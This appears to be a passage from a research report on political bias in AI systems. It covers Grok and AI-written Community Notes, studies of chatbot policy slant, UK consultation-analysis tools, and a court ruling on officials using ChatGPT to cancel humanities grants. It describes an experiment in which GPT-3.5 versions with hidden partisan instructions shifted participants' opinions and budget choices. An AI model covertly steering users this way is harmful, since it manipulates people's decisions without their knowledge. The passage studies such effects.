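Grok's answers reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from the first months after its launch. In 17.8% of them, the user asked Grok to verify something. Grok typically replied within three minutes, but the median reply had 44 views and no likes. Community Notes were slower, with a median wait of 21 hours for a displayed note, but they appear prominently under the post itself. A biased answer from Grok probably affects few people besides the person who asked, while a biased note would affect most people who see the post.

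Wack and Warren studied queries to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Community Notes can't confirm that a post is true, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. If one party's accurate posts attract more unfounded doubt, Grok can therefore correct that where Community Notes can't, although only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

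*@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, but reactions split along party lines when participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

### Notes written by AI

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. By early November, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator, a publication about online deception, put the share written by eight AI accounts at 50.3% for the first three weeks of May 2026. The largest writer is now a Grok-based system that X's owner runs through several accounts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) reports that this system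 produced 52% of displayed notes in June.

The system receives posts that users have queried or asked for notes on. A filter predicts which of them could get a helpful note, two versions of Grok research and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After a note is submitted, another model deletes it if early ratings are poor. Over four weeks in June, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The filter kept 116,649, Grok drafted notes for 76,787, the system submitted notes for 8,981, and human raters approved notes on 946.

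Human raters still decide what X displays, but the software makes nearly all of the earlier decisions. Its filter could carry a political imbalance forward because it takes into account how many notes an author's posts have received before and how raters judged those notes. If volunteers have watched one party's accounts more closely, the filter may learn to do the same, and each new note will strengthen the pattern. Closer attention to one party could also be accurate prediction, since people who have posted falsehoods may well do it again. Miller and colleagues compare results by topic, not by party, so their figures can't separate these two explanations.

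One version of Grok was trained on notes that raters had found helpful. This may discourage one-sided text, because a note that appeals to only one side rarely qualifies as helpful under the bridging algorithm. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested how well notes from their own AI writer appealed to both sides. The AI writer published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and they compared these with human notes using 108,169 ratings on a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful").

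Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes 0.098 higher than human ones, left-leaning raters 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters only about 0.012 higher. Right-leaning raters therefore found the AI notes no less acceptable than human notes, but almost all of the improvement came from neutral and left-leaning raters. The notes' sources may help explain the gap. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI writers often cite the BBC, Reuters and professional fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. For people who distrust those organisations, such notes rely on the same kind of authority that Community Notes was supposed to replace.

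The two studies seem to disagree about whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, analysed all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of those by AI and 8.9% of those by people. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. In Li and Bakker's test, X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The main difference between the studies is the choice of posts. AI writers can only respond to posts that users have already singled out, while people can write about any post, including those few raters will see. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, where the human ones usually came first and collected about twice as many ratings. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

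Requiring human approval doesn't stop every error from spreading. In October 2025, an AI account proposed a note falsely saying that a current MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but they could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz posted a tweet based on the false claim and later deleted it.

X has also tried giving people a larger role by having volunteers rate and suggest changes to "collaborative notes", which Grok has drafted since February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes and found that the suggestions made them more helpful. Grok often adopted factual corrections but rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. X still displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written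 by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

### What outsiders can't measure

Because X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, outsiders can rerun the algorithm and challenge its results. That data has no comparable record of the posts X removes. Meta's figures on its AI moderation don't include an error rate for each political side. TikTok's notes program, Footnotes, supplements its existing fact-checking, according to ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, but that description doesn't measure how TikTok's automated systems treat political posts.

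Enforcement records don't show how many permitted posts each political side made, which is the denominator of the false positive rate. To calculate that rate, a researcher needs a random sample of posts as users submitted them, including those the platform later took down, and a panel that both sides accept to decide which ones broke the rules. The obstacle is getting access to the removed posts. The sample itself needn't be large. With 400 permitted posts from each side, false positive rates of 2% and 6% would produce about 8 and 24 wrongful removals, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

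Without the platform's records, researchers often can't tell why a post or account disappeared. When Wack and Warren collected the posts for their study in August 2026, 11.5% were gone, and they couldn't separate posts that X had removed from those that users had deleted or made private. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* followed 1,778 accounts, of which 443 were no longer active by April 2022. The owners of the inactive accounts were more likely to be conservative, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had left, deleted their accounts or stopped posting.

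Outsiders also can't see the score a model gave a post, the threshold used that day, or how often human reviewers overruled the model. Reduced distribution is even harder to detect, because a post the platform shows to fewer people looks the same from outside as one few people wanted to share.

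## Experiments with AI advice on public policy

An official might ask a language model to recommend a policy, judge a political decision, or summarise what the public said about a proposal. Researchers have found signs of a left-wing slant in the models' recommendations and judgments, though much of that evidence comes from older models. Evaluations of the summarising tools that British departments now use have measured accuracy but not political slant.

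### Recommending a policy

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a study for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) tested policy recommendations from 20 chatbots, six base models and two models fine-tuned to be left-wing or right-wing. Each model answered 30 prompts on each of 27 topics, such as immigration, housing and energy, producing 810 recommendations. One prompt asked for ways the United States could "refine its policies" on a topic. GPT-4o mini labelled every recommendation left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and Rozado converted the labels to numbers and averaged them.

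All 20 chatbots gave mostly left-leaning recommendations. The base models did too, but generally leaned less. The two fine-tuned models leaned the way they were intended to, so the classifier can recognise right-leaning proposals. But it may misplace the centre, as other AI judges have done with neutral news articles. The prompt may also have contributed, because asking a model to refine a policy invites proposals for government action, which the American left favours more often on subjects such as housing.

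Rozado also compared the models' wording with speeches in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. All the chatbots' wording was closer to the Democrats'. On a million news articles, the same measure correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets, so it does pick up political lean. But the model fine-tuned to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case a balanced text would score as somewhat Democratic.

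The report ranks individual chatbots by averaging four measures: policy recommendations, congressional phrases, sentiment towards public figures and political questionnaires. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B had the smallest slant, followed by Grok and Mistral 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth, GPT-4o 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last. Gemma 1.1 2B is a very small model, so its score may partly reflect random answers. The ranking has also dated quickly. Gemini gave the most balanced answers in the Washington Post's 2026 audit, although the audit tested a newer version on a different task.

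### Voting on real motions

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* used proposals that politicians had voted on. The researchers collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, along with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action and cut the preamble, which often contains persuasive language. They then told each model to vote for or against each motion, and also allowed it to abstain on the Spanish ones.

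In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with parties of the populist or far right, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's VOX. Rewording the instructions for the Dutch and Norwegian motions sometimes changed the smaller models' votes, but the votes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were highly stable, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

A general tendency to vote yes or no could distort these agreement rates, as with the Swiss referendums. The researchers also placed the models on the same map as the parties, using the parties' votes and expert ratings of their positions. On the Dutch map, the models scored around 5 or 6 on the social axis, close to the Christian Democrats, while the most progressive parties scored 1 or 2. These scores fit poorly with the paper's description of the models as liberal-progressive, but inconsistent answers can make a model look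 moderate, as on questionnaires.

The most useful test for a decision-support tool was whether a model's vote depended on who had proposed the motion. The researchers left the text of each motion unchanged and attributed it to every party in turn. Their index for a party is

support when the motion is attributed to that party − support when no party is named

with both terms measured as a percentage of motions. If a model backs 60% of motions with no party named and 45% of the same motions when they are attributed to VOX, the index is −15.

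Naming a right-wing party as a motion's sponsor lowered most models' support for it. The effect was clearest in Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models, and GPT-4o mini showed it strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were weaker and had less to do with ideology. Some models reacted to party names in general. DeepSeek 7B became less supportive of motions from almost every Spanish party, while Llama 2 7B became more supportive. The gap between two parties' scores is a fairer measure of partisan bias, because a general reaction to party names affects both scores.

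A model could defensibly take the sponsor into account when a motion is vague, because the sponsor is a clue to what the motion would mean in practice. But an official who wants an assessment of the proposal itself would get a different answer depending on whose name was on it, and probably wouldn't notice. The open models in this test had at most nine billion weights, and the two GPT models are old, so the test needs repeating on current models.

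### Judging presidents

Newer chatbots also give very different verdicts on the two American parties' records. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, five chatbot set-ups scored 40 actions by the last four administrations, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Scores ranged from −5 to 5 and represented an action's effect on the American population over 50 years.

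| Administration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Obama | 2.65 |
| Biden | 2.04 |
| Trump, first term | −0.67 |
| Trump, second term | −2.95 |

All five set-ups ranked the administrations in this order. When two set-ups scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only 4.3% of cases. Scores varied much more for some contested actions. Those for the reshaping of the federal judiciary ran from −5 to 5, and those for expanded parole and asylum admissions were positive 54% of the time and negative 29% of the time.

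These averages don't prove bias, because nobody knows the true 50-year effects. Claude Opus 5 also helped choose the 40 actions, and a different list would have produced different averages. The chatbots' agreement doesn't show that they are right either, since they may share the same errors.

The study measured how much scores varied over time and between chatbots, but not whether rewording the prompt changed them, because every run used the same wording. It also didn't test whether naming the administration changes a score. The only change to the prompt was the order of the actions, which was new each day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, probably because of the new order.

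Changes made by the companies had larger effects. When Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chatbot halfway through the month, the average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50. On five days in September, both Opus settings gave more scores of zero than usual (8% and 14%, compared with at most 2.5% otherwise), although the interface indicated no change. An agency that tests a chatbot for slant and then uses it through an ordinary account may therefore rely on a system it never tested.

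### Whether people follow slanted advice

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether slanted advice changes what people decide. They recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without knowing that it might be slanted. Hidden instructions produced the slant. Everyone completed two tasks and had to send at least three messages in each.

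In the first task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after the conversation. Conservatives usually support one of them, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, and liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law. The researchers estimated how much each slanted model changed the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion, compared with the neutral model. A regression coefficient of b means the odds are multiplied by e^b.

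On the conservative topics, the conservative model multiplied the odds by about 2.7 among Democrats (coefficient 0.98), and the liberal model cut the odds by more than half among Republicans (coefficient −0.79). On the liberal topics, the conservative model raised the odds about fourfold in both parties. People therefore moved against their own party's usual position.

The liberal model had no additional effect on the liberal topics, because the neutral model had already moved both parties to the left. Even a balanced explanation can change opinions on an unfamiliar subject.

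The second task was closer to government work. Participants acted as a city mayor and divided money between four services, discussed their plan with the model and then made a final decision. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for participants whose model leaned towards the other party. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
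|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | 3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | 3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, about 8.4% of the budget moved towards the other party's priorities. In a $10 million budget, that would be about $840,000.

The table compares each person's first and final plans, so some of the change may come from having a second chance to think. Comparing the results with those of the neutral model removes this effect. In that comparison, the shifts were statistically significant for education in both groups, for veterans' services among Democrats, and for public safety among Republicans. The other four shifts were not significant at the usual 5% level, though both welfare results came close.

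The slanted models did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques from the neutral one, but the conservative model's responses emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's emphasized an equitable society and vulnerable residents. Of the participants, 48% asked the model for its opinion on the budget, and 20% asked for facts.

### Whether knowledge of AI protects people

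According to the paper, knowing about AI gave people slight protection. The evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their own knowledge, and only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they knew more than most people. Knowledge had one statistically significant effect, among Democrats discussing the conservative topics, and two borderline effects in the budget task. A few such results could easily arise by chance when researchers test many combinations of party, topic and service.

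The significant result may not even show resistance. Fisher and colleagues describe AI knowledge as a control variable in their regression. If they simply added it to the equation, its negative coefficient means that Democrats who knew more about AI shifted further left on average, whichever model they had used. To show resistance, they would need to test whether the slanted models had a smaller effect on people who knew more.

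About 54% of those given a slanted model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, but the researchers found no sign that the slant influenced those who did any less. The groups were small, though, and people may have noticed the slant because the model had tried to change their minds.

### From volunteers to trained officials

Fisher and colleagues did not test any officials, and their results could overstate or understate the effect on government decisions.

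The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that the slant was deliberate and strong. The models had hidden instructions to take a particular side on specific topics, while ordinary chatbot answers are often only mildly slanted or give both sides. An official who has worked on housing for ten years also knows more about it than a volunteer playing mayor for a few minutes. The volunteers had nothing to lose by changing their plans, while an official has to follow budget rules and has colleagues and elected superiors who may object.

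But officials often have to read up quickly on unfamiliar subjects, much as the volunteers did with the Lacey Act. They may also consult the same tool hundreds of times, so a slant too small to matter in one decision could add up. The experiment measured only the immediate effect of conversations that averaged about five messages. The court evidence on cancelled humanities grants shows that officials used ChatGPT, but it can't show what they would have decided without it. Finding out would take an experiment that randomly gives civil servants an ordinary model, a corrected one or none, and compares their recommendations.

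### Sorting consultation responses

Government already uses AI routinely to summarise public opinion. British ministries run about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The government's AI unit built a tool called Consult to analyse them. A full rollout across government is planned for 2027, according to the tool's waiting-list sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). The Department for Transport has its own Consultation Analysis Tool, CAT, which uses Google's Gemini models and cuts the work from months to hours, according to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026).

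According to *Consult*, a description from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), the tool first estimates whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal, then generates a list of topics and merges similar ones. If a topic expresses approval or disapproval, the tool rewrites it in neutral language. Officials can edit the list before the tool assigns topics to responses.

The evaluations measure agreement with human analysts with the F1 score. If an analyst assigns themes A and C to a response and the tool assigns only A, the tool's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so F1 is 2/(1/1 + 1/0.5), or about 0.67. The evaluators average these scores over all responses.

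In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. A second *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, covered a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested CAT with and without letting the human analysts see its output first.

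| Test | What the evaluators compared | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Tool and a reviewer correcting its output | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Tool and a reviewer correcting its output | 0.82 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Two reviewers, each correcting the tool's output | 0.71 |
| CAT, live consultations | Tool and reviewers correcting its output | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind test | Tool and analysts who had not seen its output | 0.75 |

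The Incubator for AI concludes from the benefits consultation that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other. Because the reviewers were correcting Consult's labels, that result is likely even if the tool is no better than a person. Suppose two reviewers each independently change Consult's labels on 20% of responses. Consult then matches each reviewer on 80% of responses, but the reviewers match each other on only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), or slightly more if they sometimes make the same correction.

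People may also keep a doubtful label because it is already there. CAT's blind test avoids both problems, so its score of 0.75 is the most informative in the table. The two CAT scores come from different consultations, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much reviewers defer to the tool.

Consult's scores varied more on responses from a third-party campaign about disability benefits. It first scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer, it scored 0.86. A jump that large suggests the score depends heavily on how the evaluators organise the review.

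### Were minority views lost?

Consult missed some less common views in the Scottish test. The label "Other" was for responses that gave a reason not on the list of themes. Consult applied it 47 times, and reviewers applied it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were replacing "No Reason Given", which Consult had applied even though the respondent had given a reason.

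Not all 793 uses of "Other" meant that a theme was missing. Reviewers sometimes chose it to mark a negative tone, or because they had overlooked a theme on the list. They later found that most of the responses would have fitted themes on Consult's original, longer list. Those views were lost when the list was shortened. Both the software and the policy staff, who approved the final version, contributed to the loss.

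In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked about 3,200 responses in the main round (4.5%) as fitting none of the themes. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this low rate as evidence that the list missed no common theme, but the list could still have missed minority views. The Incubator's test of whether Consult ranked the themes correctly also left out every theme found in fewer than 5% of responses.

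In a blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that analysts had identified, or 75%, without human help. On individual questions the figure ranged from 57% to 85%. Officials then read a random sample of responses to look for missing themes, but a sample can easily miss a rare view. If 1,000 of 100,000 respondents, or 1%, hold a view, a random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance.

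Analysis by people alone can also miss minority views. The Department for Transport recommends that analysts draw up their themes from 100 to 200 responses, whereas CAT processes all of them and searches separately for rare but important points. It could preserve minority views better than the old method, but the department hasn't shown this because the reviewers who checked the rare points started from CAT's list.

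Free-form summaries carry a greater risk, since they don't have to report how many people held each view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Summaries can also change with the order of the contributions, according to the research reviewed in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). A minority position can be on the left or the right, so neither finding shows a consistent partisan slant. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that political bias in summaries has been little studied, and warns that models may leave out speakers because of when they spoke in a debate.

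*DOCKET* (2026) compared real comments on proposed American regulations with comments written by models. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and the models made almost no claims from personal experience. Counting left-wing and right-wing views would miss this difference. The paper predicts that AI summaries will also favour procedural points, but the experiment did not test summaries.

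### How grouping changes what a minister reads

A tool can label every response correctly and still change which theme appears most common. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a charge for driving into a city. Cleaner air comes up in 250 responses, the cost to small businesses in 180 and the cost to poorer drivers in 170, with 30 people mentioning both costs. If the tool lists the costs separately, the minister reads that cleaner air was the most common theme. If it merges them, cost comes first with 320 responses (180 + 170 − 30). The F1 score would be perfect in both cases, because it only measures whether the tool applied the chosen themes correctly.

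Real consultations involve choices like this. For example, the Scottish reviewers split a single theme about legally protected characteristics into one theme for each characteristic. If a tool tended to merge one side's arguments and split the other's, it would change how the arguments ranked, but these evaluations would not count that as a mistake.

Small labelling errors can also change the order in which themes are ranked. On one Scottish question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B had 329 and A had 250. Makinson and colleagues describe such differences as having a negligible effect on the overall rankings, and no theme on that question moved more than one place. But a briefing that began with the public's main concern would have begun with a different theme after the corrections. In CAT's blind test, the themes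 on one question were so close in frequency that the correlation between the tool's ranking and the analysts' was only 0.51, compared with 0.86 overall.

Neutral wording can hide the direction of opinion too. A theme called "Impact on small businesses" covers both people who expect a proposal to ruin shops and people who expect it to help. Consult estimates agreement and disagreement separately, but a minister would see those estimates only if the briefing reported them alongside the themes.

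None of the three evaluations tested whether the tools treat left-wing and right-wing responses equally. The Incubator for AI found that Consult performed about equally well for people with and without disabilities. The Department for Transport found no consistent gap by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language, but it checked only how CAT assigned human-written themes to responses, not which themes CAT would have generated. A test for political bias could use matched pairs of responses that make equally detailed arguments for and against a proposal. Evaluators could then count how often the tool drops, merges or mislabels each side's arguments.

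## Court evidence on ChatGPT and cancelled humanities grants

The experiments on policy advice used volunteers and imaginary budgets, but a lawsuit in New York shows that officials have used a chatbot's answers in decisions about real money. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and public programmes. The officials who selected the grants had used ChatGPT to look for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

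In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (interviews under oath). She ruled without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

### How the officials chose the grants

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden took office. They rated each grant's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

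In March, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting unit, took over. One, Justin Fox, had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This slanted the selection before Fox turned to a language model, so that slant did not come from a model's training data.

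Fox then submitted the short descriptions in the staff's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and give an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI. According to McMahon, the aim was to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable".

The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has published a list of court exhibits that includes a longer version of the prompt (ACLS, 2026). This version also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Some of the replies quoted in the ruling use these phrases, and one is about 175 characters long. Either ChatGPT did not follow parts of the prompt or Fox used more than one version.

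### What the numbers count

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Cancelled grants that carried a DEI label |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE spared |

The first number comes from ACLS and the others from the ruling. According to the ruling, the ChatGPT prompts are in rows 2 to 1163 of a spreadsheet, which also comes to 1,162.

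Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 gives 91%, but this is only a rough guide to how often ChatGPT answered yes. ACLS notes that Fox labelled as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged, so some of the 1,057 labels may not have depended on ChatGPT. Of the 1,517 Biden-era grants under review, DOGE listed 1,477 (about 97%) for cancellation.

About 420 of the grants on the cancellation lists had no DEI label (1,477 − 1,057). Nate Cavanaugh, Fox's colleague, testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so the 40 grants that were kept must have been unlabelled. DOGE therefore cancelled about 420 of 460 unlabelled grants, or roughly nine in ten, which means a "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. These figures are approximate because the counts come from different lists.

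Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. ChatGPT may therefore mostly have supplied reasons for cancellations that would have happened anyway. The case is strong evidence that officials used a language model's output, but weaker evidence that it changed how many grants they cancelled.

### What ChatGPT flagged

Some of the flagged projects fit a common understanding of DEI. One was *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. ChatGPT's explanation mentioned gender-based violence and "marginalized voices".

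Other flags are much harder to explain. According to the ACLS (2026) summary of the evidence, NEH leaders conceded that some flagged grants had no connection to DEI, including grants to improve heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. ChatGPT also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate the culture of that period. It flagged a whaling museum's new pavilion because the pavilion was described as offering visitors an "inclusive" experience.

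ChatGPT flagged a grant for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but not one for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon treats this as a distinction based on race. The two descriptions differed in other ways, so they are not a controlled test, but ChatGPT's explanations support that reading. It justified its "Yes" by citing the contributions of Chinese American veterans, and its "No" by saying only that the project "focuses on veterans".

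### How much the officials checked

Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had experience managing grants or judging humanities projects. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, its size and whether any money remained to be paid. They did not read the applications. Fox did not know what definition of DEI ChatGPT used, and had done nothing to prevent it from discriminating by race.

This looks like automation bias, but the depositions suggest that Fox also agreed with many of the answers. One flagged grant funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, after the Civil War. When asked why that counted as DEI, Fox said it was "focused on a singular race". A more careful review by the same two officials might therefore have spared the whaling museum but not the documentary.

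McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the explanation in the spreadsheet showed no DEI component. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination letters under his name. At his deposition, McDonald agreed that several of the explanations made no sense.

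### The ruling and the government's defence

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had ended grants for expressing a viewpoint it disliked and for their association with the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. She found that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's explanation rested solely on such a characteristic. Finally, no law gave DOGE the power to cancel NEH grants.

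The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used it only to highlight relevant context in the grant descriptions. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", which could be a good defence for an official who reads a model's answers and then decides independently. But neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that ChatGPT had flagged and Fox had then decided not to cancel.

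McMahon held that AI-generated classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution when it adopts them in its official actions. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its spreadsheets, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Other courts don't have to follow a ruling by a single trial judge, but the reasoning would apply to any agency that acts on a model's labels without checking them.

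The government also argued that a new administration may change spending priorities, and that it does not have to fund every kind of speech. It cited *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision that upheld limits on federally funded family-planning projects. McMahon accepted that an administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But in *Rust*, officials were carrying out a limit set by Congress, whereas Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

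The government's strongest argument was probably that the case belonged in a different court. Claims for money under a government contract generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, and in two 2025 emergency orders about cancelled grants, the Supreme Court sided at least partly with the government on this point. McMahon held that those orders did not control her case because they concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, while her ruling rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. She added that the Court of Federal Claims could not hear these constitutional claims, so the government's position would have left the plaintiffs without a court. Her reasoning is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

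According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the ruling permanently bars the government from giving any effect to the cancellations, and the NEH has begun restoring the grants. It is unclear whether the government has appealed. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) mentions an appeal by the plaintiffs over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

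### How the question raised the number of flags

The political slant came from the officials' purpose and the question they asked. No one has shown that ChatGPT's training data caused it. The question's wording alone could have produced very many flags, whatever the model's political lean.

The words "at all" set a very low bar. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 grants have DEI as their main purpose, 250 deal with it in part, 450 have some remote connection to it and 200 have none. A reader would flag 10% of the grants if asked whether DEI is their main purpose, but 80% if asked whether they relate "at all" to DEI. The law that created the NEH directs it to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", so applicants had good reason to use similar language, and remote connections were probably common in this case.

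Leaving DEI undefined lowered the bar further, because a project could qualify under any meaning of the term. ChatGPT's explanations suggest at least four: the project concerned a minority or women, it promised access or inclusion, it preserved some group's culture, or it improved people's well-being. If each of these fitted 40% of grants independently, the share that fitted at least one would be

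1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

In practice the meanings overlap, so the share would be lower, but it would still be well above 40%.

Forcing a yes-or-no answer can raise or lower the number of grants flagged. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% for each of 600 borderline grants. If the software always picks the likelier answer, it flags all 600. At 40%, it would flag none. The words "at all" and the missing definition make "Yes" the likelier answer in doubtful cases, and the forced choice then causes those grants to be flagged. An "unclear" option would have let the model refer them to a person.

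ChatGPT gave its answer before its explanation, which may also have mattered. Unless a model reasons before replying, an explanation written after "Yes" is more likely to justify that answer than to question it. This could account for some of the stranger explanations, such as the one about the Dutch colonial house. Asking for the evidence before the answer would have reduced the problem, though 120 characters left little room for evidence.

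McMahon suggests another cause, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and supplied them. This is plausible, since models adapt their answers to information about the user. But Fox's question didn't reveal any political views, and nobody has tested this explanation on the grant descriptions.

ChatGPT's own political lean could still have contributed. Many of its explanations use DEI as praise, calling projects "inclusive" or in line with DEI principles. A model that associates DEI with worthwhile work might label almost any worthwhile project as DEI. In that case, a left-wing lean would have helped a conservative administration cancel grants. To test this, researchers could retrain one copy of a model on left-wing text and another on right-wing text, as Feng and colleagues did to study hate speech detection, and then give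 both Fox's question. If both copies flagged about nine in ten grants, the model's lean would matter little.

### Checks that would have exposed the problem

NEH staff had already rated the grants themselves, so the officials could have compared ChatGPT's answers with those ratings. A large number of "Yes" answers for grants that staff had rated "not applicable" should have been a warning. The staff ratings were imperfect because they also relied on broad categories, but the comparison would have taken almost no effort.

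A labelled sample would have been better, and even a small one would have shown that ChatGPT's labels were unusable. Suppose two people agree on a written definition of DEI, read 100 randomly chosen descriptions and find that 20 meet it, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If ChatGPT flags 91 of the same 100, at least 71 of its flags are wrong by that definition.

Reversing the question tests whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that labels 91% of grants as related to DEI should label only 9% as unrelated to it. If it labeled 50% as unrelated, its answers would conflict on at least 41% of the grants (91 + 50 − 100). The officials could also have replaced "DEI" with "America's national heritage". The Dutch colonial house and the Boston Pops concert recordings, both of which ChatGPT had flagged as DEI, would presumably have counted as related to that subject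 too. If nearly every grant relates "at all" to both subjects, the answers provide little information about any of them.

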